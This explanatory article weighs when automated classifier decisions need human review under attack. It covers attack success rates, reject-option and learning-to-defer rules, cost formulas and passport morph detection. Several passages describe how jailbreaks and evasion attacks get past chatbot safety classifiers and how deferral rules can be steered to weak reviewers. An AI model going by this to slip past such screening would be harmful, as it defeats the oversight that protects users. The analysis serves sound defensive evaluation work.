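# When to Send Automated Decisions to Human Review if the AI Classifier Can Be Attacked

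## Classifiers, attacks on them, and human review

A classifier is software that sorts items into categories, such as "accept" and "flag". Spam filters are a familiar example. Other classifiers screen passport photographs, medical images, airport baggage, orders for synthetic DNA and messages to chatbots, usually because there are far too many items for staff to check. Some people who submit these items deliberately try to make the classifier get the answer wrong. An organisation that expects such attacks can still let the classifier decide, send some or all cases to a human reviewer, or not automate the decision at all. Testers can measure how often attacks succeed, and the organisation should consider that figure when it chooses. How useful the figure is depends on how the testers counted and which cases the human reviewer sees.

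### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers compute a score for each item, often between 0 and 1. The system then flags items that score above a threshold and accepts the rest. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, for example, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that gives each chatbot reply a risk score, and they counted every reply above 0.5 as a successful attack. The mathematics does not require a threshold of 0.5, and whoever sets it could choose another value.

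Suppose a mail filter receives 10,000 honest messages and 100 harmful ones. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Harmful messages missed | Honest messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 2,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 cuts missed threats from 40 to 3 but makes the classifier flag 1,950 more honest messages. This trades one kind of mistake for the other without making the classifier any better at telling threats from honest messages. The false alarm rate is the share of honest messages that the classifier flags (4% in the middle row). The best row depends on how harmful missed threats and false alarms are and how valuable reviewers' time is.

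### Chance errors and deliberate ones

At a threshold of 0.5, this filter misses 15 of every 100 harmful messages. If nobody is trying to beat it, those 15 are the ones that happen to resemble harmless mail, and next month's miss rate will probably also be close to 15% if the mail stays similar. But attackers change the mail by searching for messages the filter misses and sending those, so the past miss rate no longer predicts much about the future one.

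*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attempts to cause wrong behaviour, from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns natural changes such as noise, blur or a worn sensor. The paper adds that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. A classifier that copes well with blurry photographs may still be easy to fool on purpose.

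*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a paper on Bayesian methods, reports a spam experiment in which a standard filter missed 19% of ordinary spam and 50% of spam that an attacker had slightly altered. Both figures are averages over 100 repetitions. The standard deviation rose from 2 percentage points to 25, so the miss rate was also much harder to predict under attack.

Attacks on a screening system cause one of two kinds of error. Evasion makes a harmful item pass as harmless, as when a fraudulent email reaches the inbox. The other kind is a forced false alarm, where a harmless item is flagged, such as a genuine job offer that goes to the junk folder because someone has interfered with the filter. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) describes attacks meant to cause so many false positives that legitimate users can no longer rely on the spam filter.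 *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) uses an older name, the "red herring" attack, for sending junk data to set off alarms.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines evasion as changing an item's classification to whatever the attacker chooses. This covers both getting threats accepted and getting harmless items flagged. For screening, it is more useful to limit the term to getting threats accepted, because forced false alarms do their damage elsewhere, by filling the reviewers' queue.

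### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate (*a*) is the share of attack attempts in which the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Much of the confusion about this rate comes from its denominator, the number of attack attempts.

Suppose 20 attacks get past the mail filter. If the testers altered 100 harmful messages that the filter normally catches, then *a* is 20%, and all 20 successes are due to the attack. If they altered 100 harmful messages without first checking whether the filter caught them, the attack may have added only 5 successes, because the filter already misses 15 in 100. That is about 6% of the 85 messages the filter would otherwise have caught. If the 20 successes are counted among all 10,100 messages that arrived, the rate is 0.2%, which mostly reflects how rare attackers are, so reading it as the strength of the filter is a serious mistake.

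The documentation of heart-library, a toolkit for testing image models, uses separate terms for the first two. "Adversarial" performance covers only the items that the model classified correctly before the attack, while "robust" performance covers every item. In the second version of the mail example, the same test gives a robust accuracy of 80% on harmful messages and an adversarial accuracy of 94% (80 out of 85).

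A further choice is whether to count attempts or targets. Much of the recent work on this concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot answer a request it should refuse, but the arithmetic carries over to any classifier that lets people try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

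Nguyen and colleagues point out that if *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published comparisons that gave the methods different numbers of tries. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. It sampled 392 replies per request for its own method and judged the most promising one, but sampled only one reply for the rival. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

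The formula needs care because an average pass rate of 1% can describe very different situations. If every harmful item has a 1% chance of passing on each try, about 60% of them will pass at least once in 90 tries. If one item in 100 always passes and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but repeated tries won't get any more items through. Real systems presumably lie somewhere between, so it helps to know both the share of individual attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of tests on its own model, gives both. In areas such as cyber attacks and influence operations, individual attempts rarely worked, but a persistent automated search could still find one that did in most scenarios.

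An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. In one part of their study, Nguyen and colleagues ran the same type of attack on 150 combinations of request and model. A crude check for the absence of refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), while a language model following written scoring instructions counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers examined 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor useful to an attacker. The screening equivalent would be an altered item that gets past the classifier but no longer does what the attacker needed.

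So a bare percentage says rather little. Besides the denominator and the test of success, a report of *a* should state four things about the attacker:

- Knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system, black-box if the attacker can do little more than submit items and see the answers, and grey-box for anything in between.
- Effort, such as the size of the alteration or the number of queries the attacker made while preparing it. heart-library recommends reporting performance as a function of effort, which gives a curve in place of a single number.
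- The number of tries at each target.
- The goal. Making a face-recognition system accept a photograph as one particular person is a different task from making it give any wrong answer.

These details can change the conclusion in either direction. A low rate may only show that the testers were weak. Vassilev and colleagues describe how defences have repeatedly done well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. In one study they cite, researchers got around 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for each. A high rate from a white-box test may reflect an attacker the organisation will seldom meet. The same NIST publication describes researchers who examined real attacks on a commercial detector of phishing pages and found that the attackers had used fairly simple methods, not the optimisation techniques common in the research literature. White-box tests are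 still worth running because they estimate the worst case, but their results shouldn't be read as a forecast for ordinary traffic.

### Three ways to involve a person

"Human review" can mean that a person decides every case and the classifier only advises. The classifier may instead decide most cases, with a person deciding the ones sent to them. Or it may decide every case while a person monitors the results and can step in.

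The usual phrase, "human in the loop", blurs these distinctions. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition, which requires human input only "at some level", and objects that it is too vague to mean anything in practice. More precise labels exist, but authors do not agree on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places the person in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and handling exceptions) or over the loop (reviewing aggregate performance). *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) instead uses Baum and Laux's test, under which a person is in the loop if the process can produce no output without them, and on the loop if they can only correct its output. By that test, someone who decides referred cases is in the loop for those cases but has no part in the others, which matter a great deal when the classifier is attacked.

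According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, having a person approve every case gives the strongest control but is slow, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring for exceptions depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing aggregate results scales well but reveals harm to individuals late. Adding a person also does not reliably improve the outcome. *Humanwashing* cites a survey of over a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, although combining them brought gains where the AI was not outperforming the people.

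Escalation means moving a case from the classifier to a person, or from one reviewer to a better-equipped one. The first kind needs a trigger, which designers may forget to build. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases as a flawed assumption about human oversight. It warns that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if it has no explicit mechanism for deferring to a person. For the second kind, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who overrides a wrong result and reports the pattern to a clinical safety officer, after which a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the patients affected. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises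 that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production until its developers have dealt with the underlying risks.

### Flagged items and accepted items

Reviewers of flagged items and reviewers of accepted items do different jobs. Reviewers of flagged items check a small set that the classifier has already marked as possibly harmful, and a fair share of those items are. Reviewers of accepted items search a large set for the few threats the classifier missed, with no hint about where they are.

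A successful evasion ends up among the accepted messages, almost by definition. In the mail filter example with a threshold of 0.5, attackers might now alter all 100 harmful messages. If *a* is 20% for the 85 that the filter normally catches, another 17 get through, which leaves 32 harmful messages among 9,632 accepted ones. The flagged pile shrinks from 485 messages to 468, and reviewers find 68 threats in it instead of 85. To them, the attack looks like a month with fewer threats. Because they see only flagged messages, they would stop none of the 32 even if they made no mistakes.

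This limits the evidence from the phishing detector, which sent the cases it was uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers identified 100 deliberate attacks, none of which had received a confident "harmless" rating. Attacks that did receive that rating never entered the sample, so nobody can calculate the detector's attack success rate from the analysts' queue.

People who do look at accepted items are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong alert, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. Reviewers risk commission errors on flagged items and omission errors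 on accepted ones. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than when they had no software at all. The EDPS argues that if reviewers accept an output mainly because a system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

One partial answer is a random audit, in which people review a sample of the items the classifier accepted. The EDPS checklist recommends a similar practice of sampling decision logs at a fixed rate (10% in its example) and including both positive and negative outcomes. In the mail example, a 10% audit would cover about 963 accepted messages, including on average about three of the 32 harmful ones, which the reviewer would still have to recognise.

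## Calculating when human review is worth its cost

Human review costs money on every case and stops only some attacks, so an organisation has to work out when stopping those attacks is worth more than the reviewers' time. The calculation starts from C. K. Chow's rule for systems that may decline to decide a case, published in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule deals with ordinary uncertainty, but an attacker adds terms to the calculation, some of which are hard to measure.

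### Chow's rule

Deciding whether to refer an item to a person requires estimating the expected loss from the best decision the classifier could make. If that loss exceeds the cost of referral, a person should review the item. If the loss is smaller, the classifier should decide. If the two are equal, both choices are equally good, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*.

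*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-category example in which referring a case costs 0.2 and a mistake in either direction costs 1. The classifier should then decide a case only if its confidence is above 80%. Whether its confidence is 88% or 96% makes no difference, since both are above the cut-off.

The two kinds of error in a screening system rarely cost the same. Suppose that in the mail filter example a missed harmful message costs $100, blocking an honest message costs $20, and a review costs $2 and always gives the right answer. If the probability that a message is harmful is *P*, the expected loss is 100*P* dollars from accepting it and 20(1 − *P*) dollars from blocking it. These costs set two thresholds instead of one. The filter should accept messages when *P* is below 2%, block them when *P* is above 90%, and refer those in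 between, where the $2 review costs less than either expected loss.

Franc and colleagues describe two options for organisations that cannot express a missed threat and an hour of staff time in the same unit. The first is to set a maximum error rate for the automatic decisions and automate as many cases as possible within it. The second is to fix the share of cases that the classifier must decide and minimise the errors among those, which suits an office with a limited number of reviewers. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy in both cases, as under Chow's rule, is to rank items by expected loss and refer those above a cut-off, though the position of the cut-off differs.

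That proof assumes the true probabilities are known, but a real classifier only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. The errors in that work are accidental, whereas an attacker deliberately causes errors on harmful items.

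### Adding an attacker

Since an attacker can change an item's score, it is safer to begin with the whole pile of accepted items than with the score of each one. Let *q* be the attack prevalence, the share of all submitted items that are attacks. Out of *N* items, *qN* are attacks, and the classifier accepts *qaN* of them. The other (1 − *q*)*N* are honest, and the classifier accepts (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*N* of those, where *f* is the false alarm rate. The share of attacks among accepted items is therefore

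$$p = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)(1-f)}.$$

In the mail example, 32 of the 9,632 accepted messages were harmful, so *p* is 0.33%. The formula uses *a* calculated over all 100 harmful messages (32%), not just the 85 that the filter normally catches (20%).

The remaining inputs describe the costs and the reviewers:

- *L* is the loss from one missed attack.
- *c* is the cost of one review.
- *h* is the reviewer catch rate, the share of accepted attacks that a reviewer then stops.
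- *e* is the share of honest items that reviewers wrongly reject, and *W* is the cost of each such rejection.

Without review, an accepted item has an expected loss of *pL*. With review, the organisation pays *c*, still loses *p*(1 − *h*)*L* on the attacks that reviewers miss, and loses (1 − *p*)*eW* on honest items that they reject. Review therefore pays when

$$p\,h\,L > c + (1-p)\,e\,W.$$

If reviewers hardly ever reject honest items, *e* is close to zero and the last term disappears. Putting the expression for *p* into the inequality and solving for *a* gives the break-even attack success rate:

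$$a^* = \frac{c\,(1-q)(1-f)}{q\,(hL - c)}.$$

Reviewing all accepted items saves money if *a* is above *a*\* and loses money if it is below. It can save money only if *hL* is larger than *c*, because otherwise a review costs more than it saves even on an item that is certainly an attack. If *e* is not negligible, the only change to the formula for *a*\* is that *c* + *eW* replaces *c* in the numerator. When attacks are rare and false alarms few, *a*\* is close to *c*/(*qhL*), which is easier to remember and usually accurate enough.

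### A worked example

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 submitted items is an attack, the classifier flags 1% of honest items, a review costs $5, a missed attack costs $1 million, and reviewers stop half the attacks they see. The break-even rate is then about 9.9%.

In a million items, for example, 100 are attacks and 999,900 are honest, and the classifier accepts about 989,900 of the honest ones. Reviewing these honest items costs about $4.95 million. If 9.9% of the attacks succeed, the classifier accepts 9.9 attacks and reviewers stop about 4.95 of them, which saves $4.95 million. At a success rate of 20%, the same review would save $10 million.

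Changing one input at a time gives the following rates.

| Change to the example | Break-even rate *a*\* |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9% |
| Reviewers stop 30% of attacks instead of 50% | 16.5% |
| A missed attack costs $10 million | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 items is an attack | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 items is an attack | 99% |
| Reviewers wrongly reject 1% of honest items, at $200 each | 13.9% |

The two rows on attack prevalence matter most in practice. If an organisation knows only that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 items are attacks, it cannot tell whether its break-even rate is 1% or 99%, and testing the classifier will not settle that. The break-even rate can also exceed 100%. In the original example, this happens when reviewers stop fewer than about 5% of attacks, and reviewing everything would then lose money even if every attack got past the classifier.

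The calculation does not account for limits on staff. A person may also have a legal right to a human decision, regardless of what the review costs.

### When reviewers miss most attacks

In the second row of the table, worse reviewers raise the break-even rate. An organisation whose reviewers miss more attacks therefore seems to have less reason to worry about the classifier, which is counterintuitive.

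Suppose testers find that *a* is 15%. Without review, the organisation expects to lose $15 million per million items. Reviewing those items costs $4.95 million. If reviewers stop half the attacks, review saves $7.5 million and is worthwhile. If they stop only 30%, it saves $4.5 million, which is less than it costs. Even then, the classifier is not safe to use alone, because the expected loss without review is still $15 million. The inequality only compares this kind of review with no review, and in this case both are expensive.

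A more accurate check may make review worthwhile even if it costs more. If specialists charge $12 per item and stop 95% of attacks, reviewing the same accepted items costs about $11.9 million and saves $14.25 million. Their break-even rate is 12.5%, compared with 16.5% for the cheaper reviewers. The break-even rate depends roughly on the cost of a review divided by the catch rate, which is $12.63 for the specialists and $16.67 for the others.

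If no such check exists, the organisation should consider changing the process or not automating the decision. In the example, unreviewed attacks cost an average of $15 per submitted item. Suppose that collecting the item in person costs $8 more than automatic screening and lets through only 4 attacks in 100. The total is then $12 per item, so the automated system is more expensive despite its lower running costs. This holds only if the alternative does something that reviewers of accepted items cannot, such as denying the attacker a chance to alter the item. Otherwise, keeping the classifier and having reviewers check what it accepts would be cheaper.

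The catch rate is also easy to overestimate. Reviewers may catch most of the classifier's ordinary mistakes but miss many attacks, because an item altered to look harmless to software may look harmless to a person too. Automation bias can lower the rate further when reviewers know that the classifier accepted the item. So *h* should come from tests on successful attacks, with reviewers working under normal conditions and at their normal speed.

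### Referring the cases the classifier is unsure about

Reviewing every accepted item gives up much of what automation saves. The common compromise is to send reviewers only the items with the lowest classifier confidence. This amounts to using Chow's rule with the classifier's score in place of the true probability.

This is sensible for ordinary errors. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline a case. The item may be ambiguous, for example because both harmful and harmless items share its features. More training data will not necessarily help, but a person who can find out more about the item may do better. Or the item may be novel, meaning unlike anything in the training data. The survey lists deliberately misleading items as one source of novelty, alongside broken sensors and gaps in the training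 set.

Ambiguous items tend to get middling scores, but items far from the training data can get high scores even though the model may be inaccurate there. Designers can place a separate filter in front of the classifier to catch these unfamiliar items. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any classifier but often performs less well than it could, because it cannot always use information about the classifier's errors. A referral rule that uses the classifier's output instead depends heavily on how good the confidence measure is.

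An attacker can also manipulate the score used to decide which messages go to human review. Suppose the filter flags messages that score above 0.5 and refers those between 0.3 and 0.5 to a reviewer. If an attack lowers a harmful message's score from 0.9 to 0.45, the filter doesn't flag the message but still refers it. If the attack lowers the score to 0.1, the message is neither flagged nor reviewed.

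Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, found that the classifier was no less confident in decisions reversed by an attack than in the correct decisions they replaced. If attacked items have the same spread of confidence as unattacked ones, referring the least confident 10% of accepted items will send reviewers only about 10% of the attacks, the same share as referring 10% at random.

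Some evidence points the other way. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tested eight systems that screen text, including a commercial classifier called Jev. Jev normally flagged 79 of 100 harmful requests. The strongest attack on it in that part of the study got 7 of those 79 accepted, all with low confidence, so a rule that refers low-confidence decisions would have sent all 7 to a person. Another 12 requests dropped from "block" to "review", one of them with high confidence.

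Seven cases are a small sample: even if 35% of successful attacks left the classifier confident, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in seven. Li and colleagues also measured this for only one system, since the others did not compute their own confidence. Whether low confidence exposes attacks seems to depend on the classifier and the attack, so an organisation that relies on low confidence to catch them should test its own system, including with attacks that try to keep confidence high.

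### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every referral, however good the reviewer is at that kind of case. *Learning to defer* drops this assumption by training a system to predict whether the classifier or the reviewer is more likely to be right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if every mistake costs the same and consulting the reviewer is free, the system should refer a case when the reviewer's chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's. If a referral has a fixed cost whatever the reviewer says, the problem reduces to Chow's.

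This can reverse the usual advice to defer when the classifier's confidence is low. If a classifier is 90% sure about a scan and a radiologist is right about such scans 97% of the time, the system should defer. If the classifier is 55% sure and the radiologist is right about such scans no more than half the time, deferring makes errors more likely. The expert may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as details withheld for privacy reasons, and the system has to learn from past decisions where that information helps.

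Training a classifier, estimating the expert's accuracy separately and comparing the two is not always enough. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the data contain two groups, the expert is always right about the larger one, and the classifier can only separate categories with a straight line. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and will probably separate the categories properly in neither. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the other one well. Their method does this by adding "defer" as an extra classifier output, and it needs a record of cases that the expert has already decided.

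*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) considers a choice among several experts. The ideal rule is much the same as for one expert. The system uses the expert most likely to be right, unless the classifier is at least as likely to be right. Training is the difficult part, because the standard method gives seven times the usual weight to an example that six of eight experts get right, so the system learns mostly from easy cases. One proposed correction rewards a single correct expert per example but lowers the scores of the other experts who were also right, which can keep the system from choosing a specialist in rare cases. In a screening system, that specialist may be the person who can recognise an unusual attack. The paper avoids both problems by estimating each expert's accuracy separately.

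### Attacks on the deferral rule

A learned deferral rule is a model that reads the submitted item, so an attacker can try to fool it too. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied attacks in which a small change to the item sends it to the wrong decision-maker without changing the answer that the classifier or any expert would give. The attacker might want to reach the weakest reviewer, overload a reviewer, or send paid work to an accomplice.

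Their main experiment used CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. A model and three simulated experts classified the photographs, and each expert was right 94% of the time on certain categories. One expert covered only a few categories, and the attacker knew this. The researchers compared an existing deferral method with their own defence, which trains the deferral rule to make the same choice when someone slightly alters a photograph.

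| Situation | Accuracy, existing method | Accuracy, with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that misdirects cases in general | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that sends cases to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The attack reduced the accuracy of the whole system by more than 55 percentage points without making any expert less competent. Similar drops occurred on other tasks. In a test of object detection in photographs, the standard accuracy score fell from 44.4 to 9.7 with the existing method, but only from 43.9 to 39.0 with the defence.

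On CIFAR-100, the defence lowers accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when nobody attacks. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the figures in the first two rows imply that the defence is worth having once the attacker alters more than about 15% of items. Few screening systems face that many attacks. If 1 item in 10,000 is attacked, a mistake on an attacked item would have to be about 1,800 times as harmful as an ordinary one to justify the defence. That may well be true where a missed attack costs $1 million, but it is much less likely for spam.

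These experiments used simulated experts, and real reviewers could perform better or worse. A person who receives a case outside their expertise might notice and pass it on. They might also get tired as the queue grows, which the simulation leaves out. The accuracy figures should therefore not be used as *h* in the break-even formula. The experiments do show that a referral rule needs attack tests separate from those on the classifier.

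### How uncertain the inputs are

Testers often report that no attack succeeded, but this doesn't justify entering zero for *a*. If the true success rate were 3%, 100 independent attacks would all fail with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%. So 100 failures are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, using a one-sided 95% bound. In general, the bound after *n* independent tests without a success is about 3/*n*.

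The number of failed attacks needed to rule out reviewing everything depends on the break-even rate. If the rate is 9.9%, 100 test attacks that all fail are fairly strong evidence that this type of attack does not justify reviewing everything. If a missed attack costs $10 million and the break-even rate is 1.0%, the organisation needs about 300 failures, with no successes, to reach the same conclusion. Results close to the break-even rate are less informative. Ten successes in 100 tests give a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%, which includes the 9.9% break-even rate and so leaves the choice open.

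Some published intervals leave out this uncertainty. Li and colleagues report a success rate of zero for several attacks on Jev, with an interval from 0% to 0%. They calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the observed results. If the observed results contain no successes, the new samples can't either, so the interval will be 0% to 0% however few tests the researchers ran. With no successes in 79 requests, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3.7%.

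The tests also have to be independent. A hundred tests made up of ten slight variations on each of ten items may provide little more information than ten tests, and if ten attacks all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is still 26%. Some classifiers also sometimes give different answers to the same item. When Li and colleagues resubmitted unaltered items, the general-purpose language models in their study changed their decision 4.0% to 8.6% of the time. An attack success rate of 5% on such a system could be mostly noise.

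A larger worry is that these bounds apply only to the attacks the testers tried. Real attackers can adapt to what fails, and if they can resubmit an item, the success rate per attempt understates the chance that it gets through. Changing the task can matter just as much. Two attacks that never worked when Jev screened requests to a chatbot succeeded on 19% and 24% of the phishing emails it normally flags.

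Even an adaptive test can miss the worst case. In the phishing test, an automated search that adjusted its attack to Jev's answers succeeded on 6 or 7 of 50 emails, while the best attack written in advance got 29% of normally flagged emails through. An attacker would use whichever worked better, so it is safer to base the break-even calculation on the highest credible success rate from several serious attempts than on the average.

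Attack prevalence is even harder to estimate, because the flagged pile contains only the attacks that failed. If reviewers find 90 attacks there, the organisation may have received 100 attacks, of which 10% succeeded, or 900, of which 90% succeeded. Reviewers can't tell which from the pile alone. Prevalence also changes over time, since news of a successful attack is likely to attract more attackers.

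A random audit avoids part of this problem. It samples the accepted pile directly, so it can estimate *p* without separate figures for *q* and *a*, and the original inequality requires only *p*. Unlike with confidence-based referral, altering an item doesn't change its chance of selection. But an audit can require a large sample. In the worked example, review is worth its cost if more than 1 in 100,000 accepted items is an attack. To show with 95% confidence that the true share is lower, reviewers who recognise half the attacks would have to examine about 600,000 items and find no attacks. That would cost $3 million, compared with $4.95 million for reviewing everything.

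A smaller audit can easily give false reassurance. Suppose the classifier accepts ten attacks in a million items and reviewers audit 10% of what it accepts. Each attack has a 10% chance of being selected and, if selected, a 50% chance of being recognized. The audit has about a 60% chance of finding none of them, even though the attack rate is just above the point where full review becomes worth its cost.

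Audits work better when auditors have more time or better equipment than ordinary reviewers, because a higher catch rate reduces the sample they need. Organisations can also combine results over several months if the attacks have not changed much. Audits are valuable mainly for the information they provide. Judging them by the attacks they stop rarely makes sense, because each item costs and saves the same as it would under full review.

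### Choosing which cases to refer

Ordinary errors and attacks call for different referral rules, and a system can use both. For ordinary errors, it is reasonable to refer items when the classifier's confidence is low or, if there are enough past decisions to learn from, when a trained model predicts that the reviewer would do better than the classifier. For attacks, the organisation should base referral on facts that the attacker cannot easily change by altering the item. The most useful are how serious a mistake would be and where the item came from.

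The inequality implies referring items to human review according to how much a mistake would cost. With an attack success rate of 15% and the other inputs from the example, a $5 review of an accepted item is worth its cost only if a missed attack would cost more than about $660,000. This threshold doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, so a person should review even an item the classifier is sure about if the stakes are high enough.

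Referring items by source can save much more. Suppose that 10,000 of the million items come from new accounts with no history, and that these items include 60 of the 100 attacks. At a success rate of 15%, the classifier accepts 9 of those 60 attacks. Reviewing all the accepted items from new accounts costs about $49,000 and stops 4.5 attacks on average, worth $4.5 million. Reviewing the accepted items from all other accounts would cost another $4.9 million and stop 3 more attacks, worth $3 million. Review breaks even at an attack success rate of 0.16% for new accounts and 24.5% for the others. The 9.9% for the whole system is a weighted average of these two rates.

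This only works while the source is hard to fake. If attackers learn that new accounts get extra checks, some will buy or steal old ones, so a verified identity or a long payment history is a better basis for the rule than account age. Honest newcomers also bear most of the delays and wrongful rejections, and the organisation should count those costs in *eW* for that group. It will still need random audits of the items it does not refer, because otherwise it could not tell that attackers had switched to sources that avoid review.

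## Morphed passport photographs and the capacity to investigate them

A morph is a photograph blended from two or more faces. If a passport office prints one on a passport, two people may be able to travel on it, because the picture resembles each of them closely enough to satisfy a border guard or a face recognition system. The passport is genuine, so checks for forgery won't reveal the problem.

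The risk arises mainly where applicants supply their own photographs, and better face recognition has not removed it. In May 2026 Mei Ngan, a computer scientist at NIST, presented test results for several leading systems. The rate at which these systems fail to recognise people in ordinary photographs is much lower than it was seven years ago, but their vulnerability to morphs has fallen little, if at all, according to the Biometric Update trade news report *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

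Nobody knows how common morphs are. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that at a 2025 workshop, the biometrics researcher Christoph Busch called the question impossible to answer. In a survey at a NIST conference, 10 of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another 6 said they had seen at least 50. These counts include only incidents that somebody noticed, and some respondents may have counted the same ones. The survey suggests that morphs are a real problem, but it can't show what share of applications contain them.

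### Single-image and differential detectors

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance for organisations that want to use morph detectors, describes two types of detector. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph and looks for traces of blending, such as inconsistent skin texture or oddities around the iris. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with one that officials know is genuine, such as a picture taken at a border gate.

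Single-image detectors learn the traces that particular morphing programs leave, so they often fail on morphs from programs they were not trained on. Differential detectors usually use face recognition to check how well the identities in the two photographs match, so they depend much less on which program made the morph.

When NIST announced the guidance in August 2025, it reported that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs made with familiar software, at a false alarm rate of 1%, but could miss well over 60% of those made with unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors missed between 10% and 28%, depending on how the morphs were made. Ngan's figures from May 2026 are consistent with this range. One of the leading differential detectors missed about 28% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%.

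These results are much better than those in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), where single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at the same false alarm rate. The main exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs in one set, but the university had also developed the technique used to make that set.

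NIST's *FATE MORPH* page reports each detector's miss rate, which is the share of morphs that the detector classifies as genuine. This is an attack success rate in which each morph counts as one attempt. NIST keeps some of its morphs secret from developers, which makes them a fair test of unfamiliar attacks. But the morphs are fixed in advance, so the miss rates don't cover attackers who adapt or try again.

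### NIST's three scenarios

Ngan and Grother advise organisations to choose a threshold based on how much fraud they expect, how many false alarms they can tolerate and how many cases their staff can investigate. They illustrate this with a passport office, an automated border gate and a remote enrolment system.

A passport office that expects little fraud would set a high threshold, so that the detector flags few honest applicants. It can use published test results to estimate how many false alarms each threshold would cause per day, and choose one that doesn't flag more applications than its investigators can check. Tests on its own applications may later show that it should change the threshold or hire more investigators.

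Almost all travellers at an automated border gate use their own passports, but face recognition already turns some of them away by mistake, and adding a morph detector turns away more. If face recognition wrongly rejects 2% of honest travellers and the morph detector wrongly rejects 1%, and their mistakes are unrelated, almost 3% will have to see an officer. The operator could make face recognition less strict to compensate, but the gate would then admit more people travelling on someone else's passport. The operator could also skip morph detection for passports from countries where officials supervise the photograph.

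Remote enrolment lets people apply from home using their own camera. NIST's example for this case uses a low threshold, because the system can send anyone it flags to a staffed office to finish the application. A false alarm then means a trip for the applicant but takes none of an investigator's time. This only works if people can reach such an office. An agency with 20,000 applicants a day and a false alarm rate of 10% would send about 2,000 honest people there every day.

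The passport scenario assumes that the office has already estimated how common morphs are, which is difficult if nobody has been looking for them. Ngan suggests running a detector in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. The office would then learn its real false alarm rate without delaying anyone's passport. It would also learn the minimum number of morphs, since the detector will miss some.

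### A day's alarms

Suppose that a passport office receives 20,000 applications a day and two of them contain morphs. This is the same attack prevalence, 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier worked example. If the detector has a false alarm rate of 1% and catches 70% of morphs, the expected number of alarms is

$$19{,}998 \times 0.01 + 2 \times 0.7 \approx 200 + 1.4 \approx 201.$$

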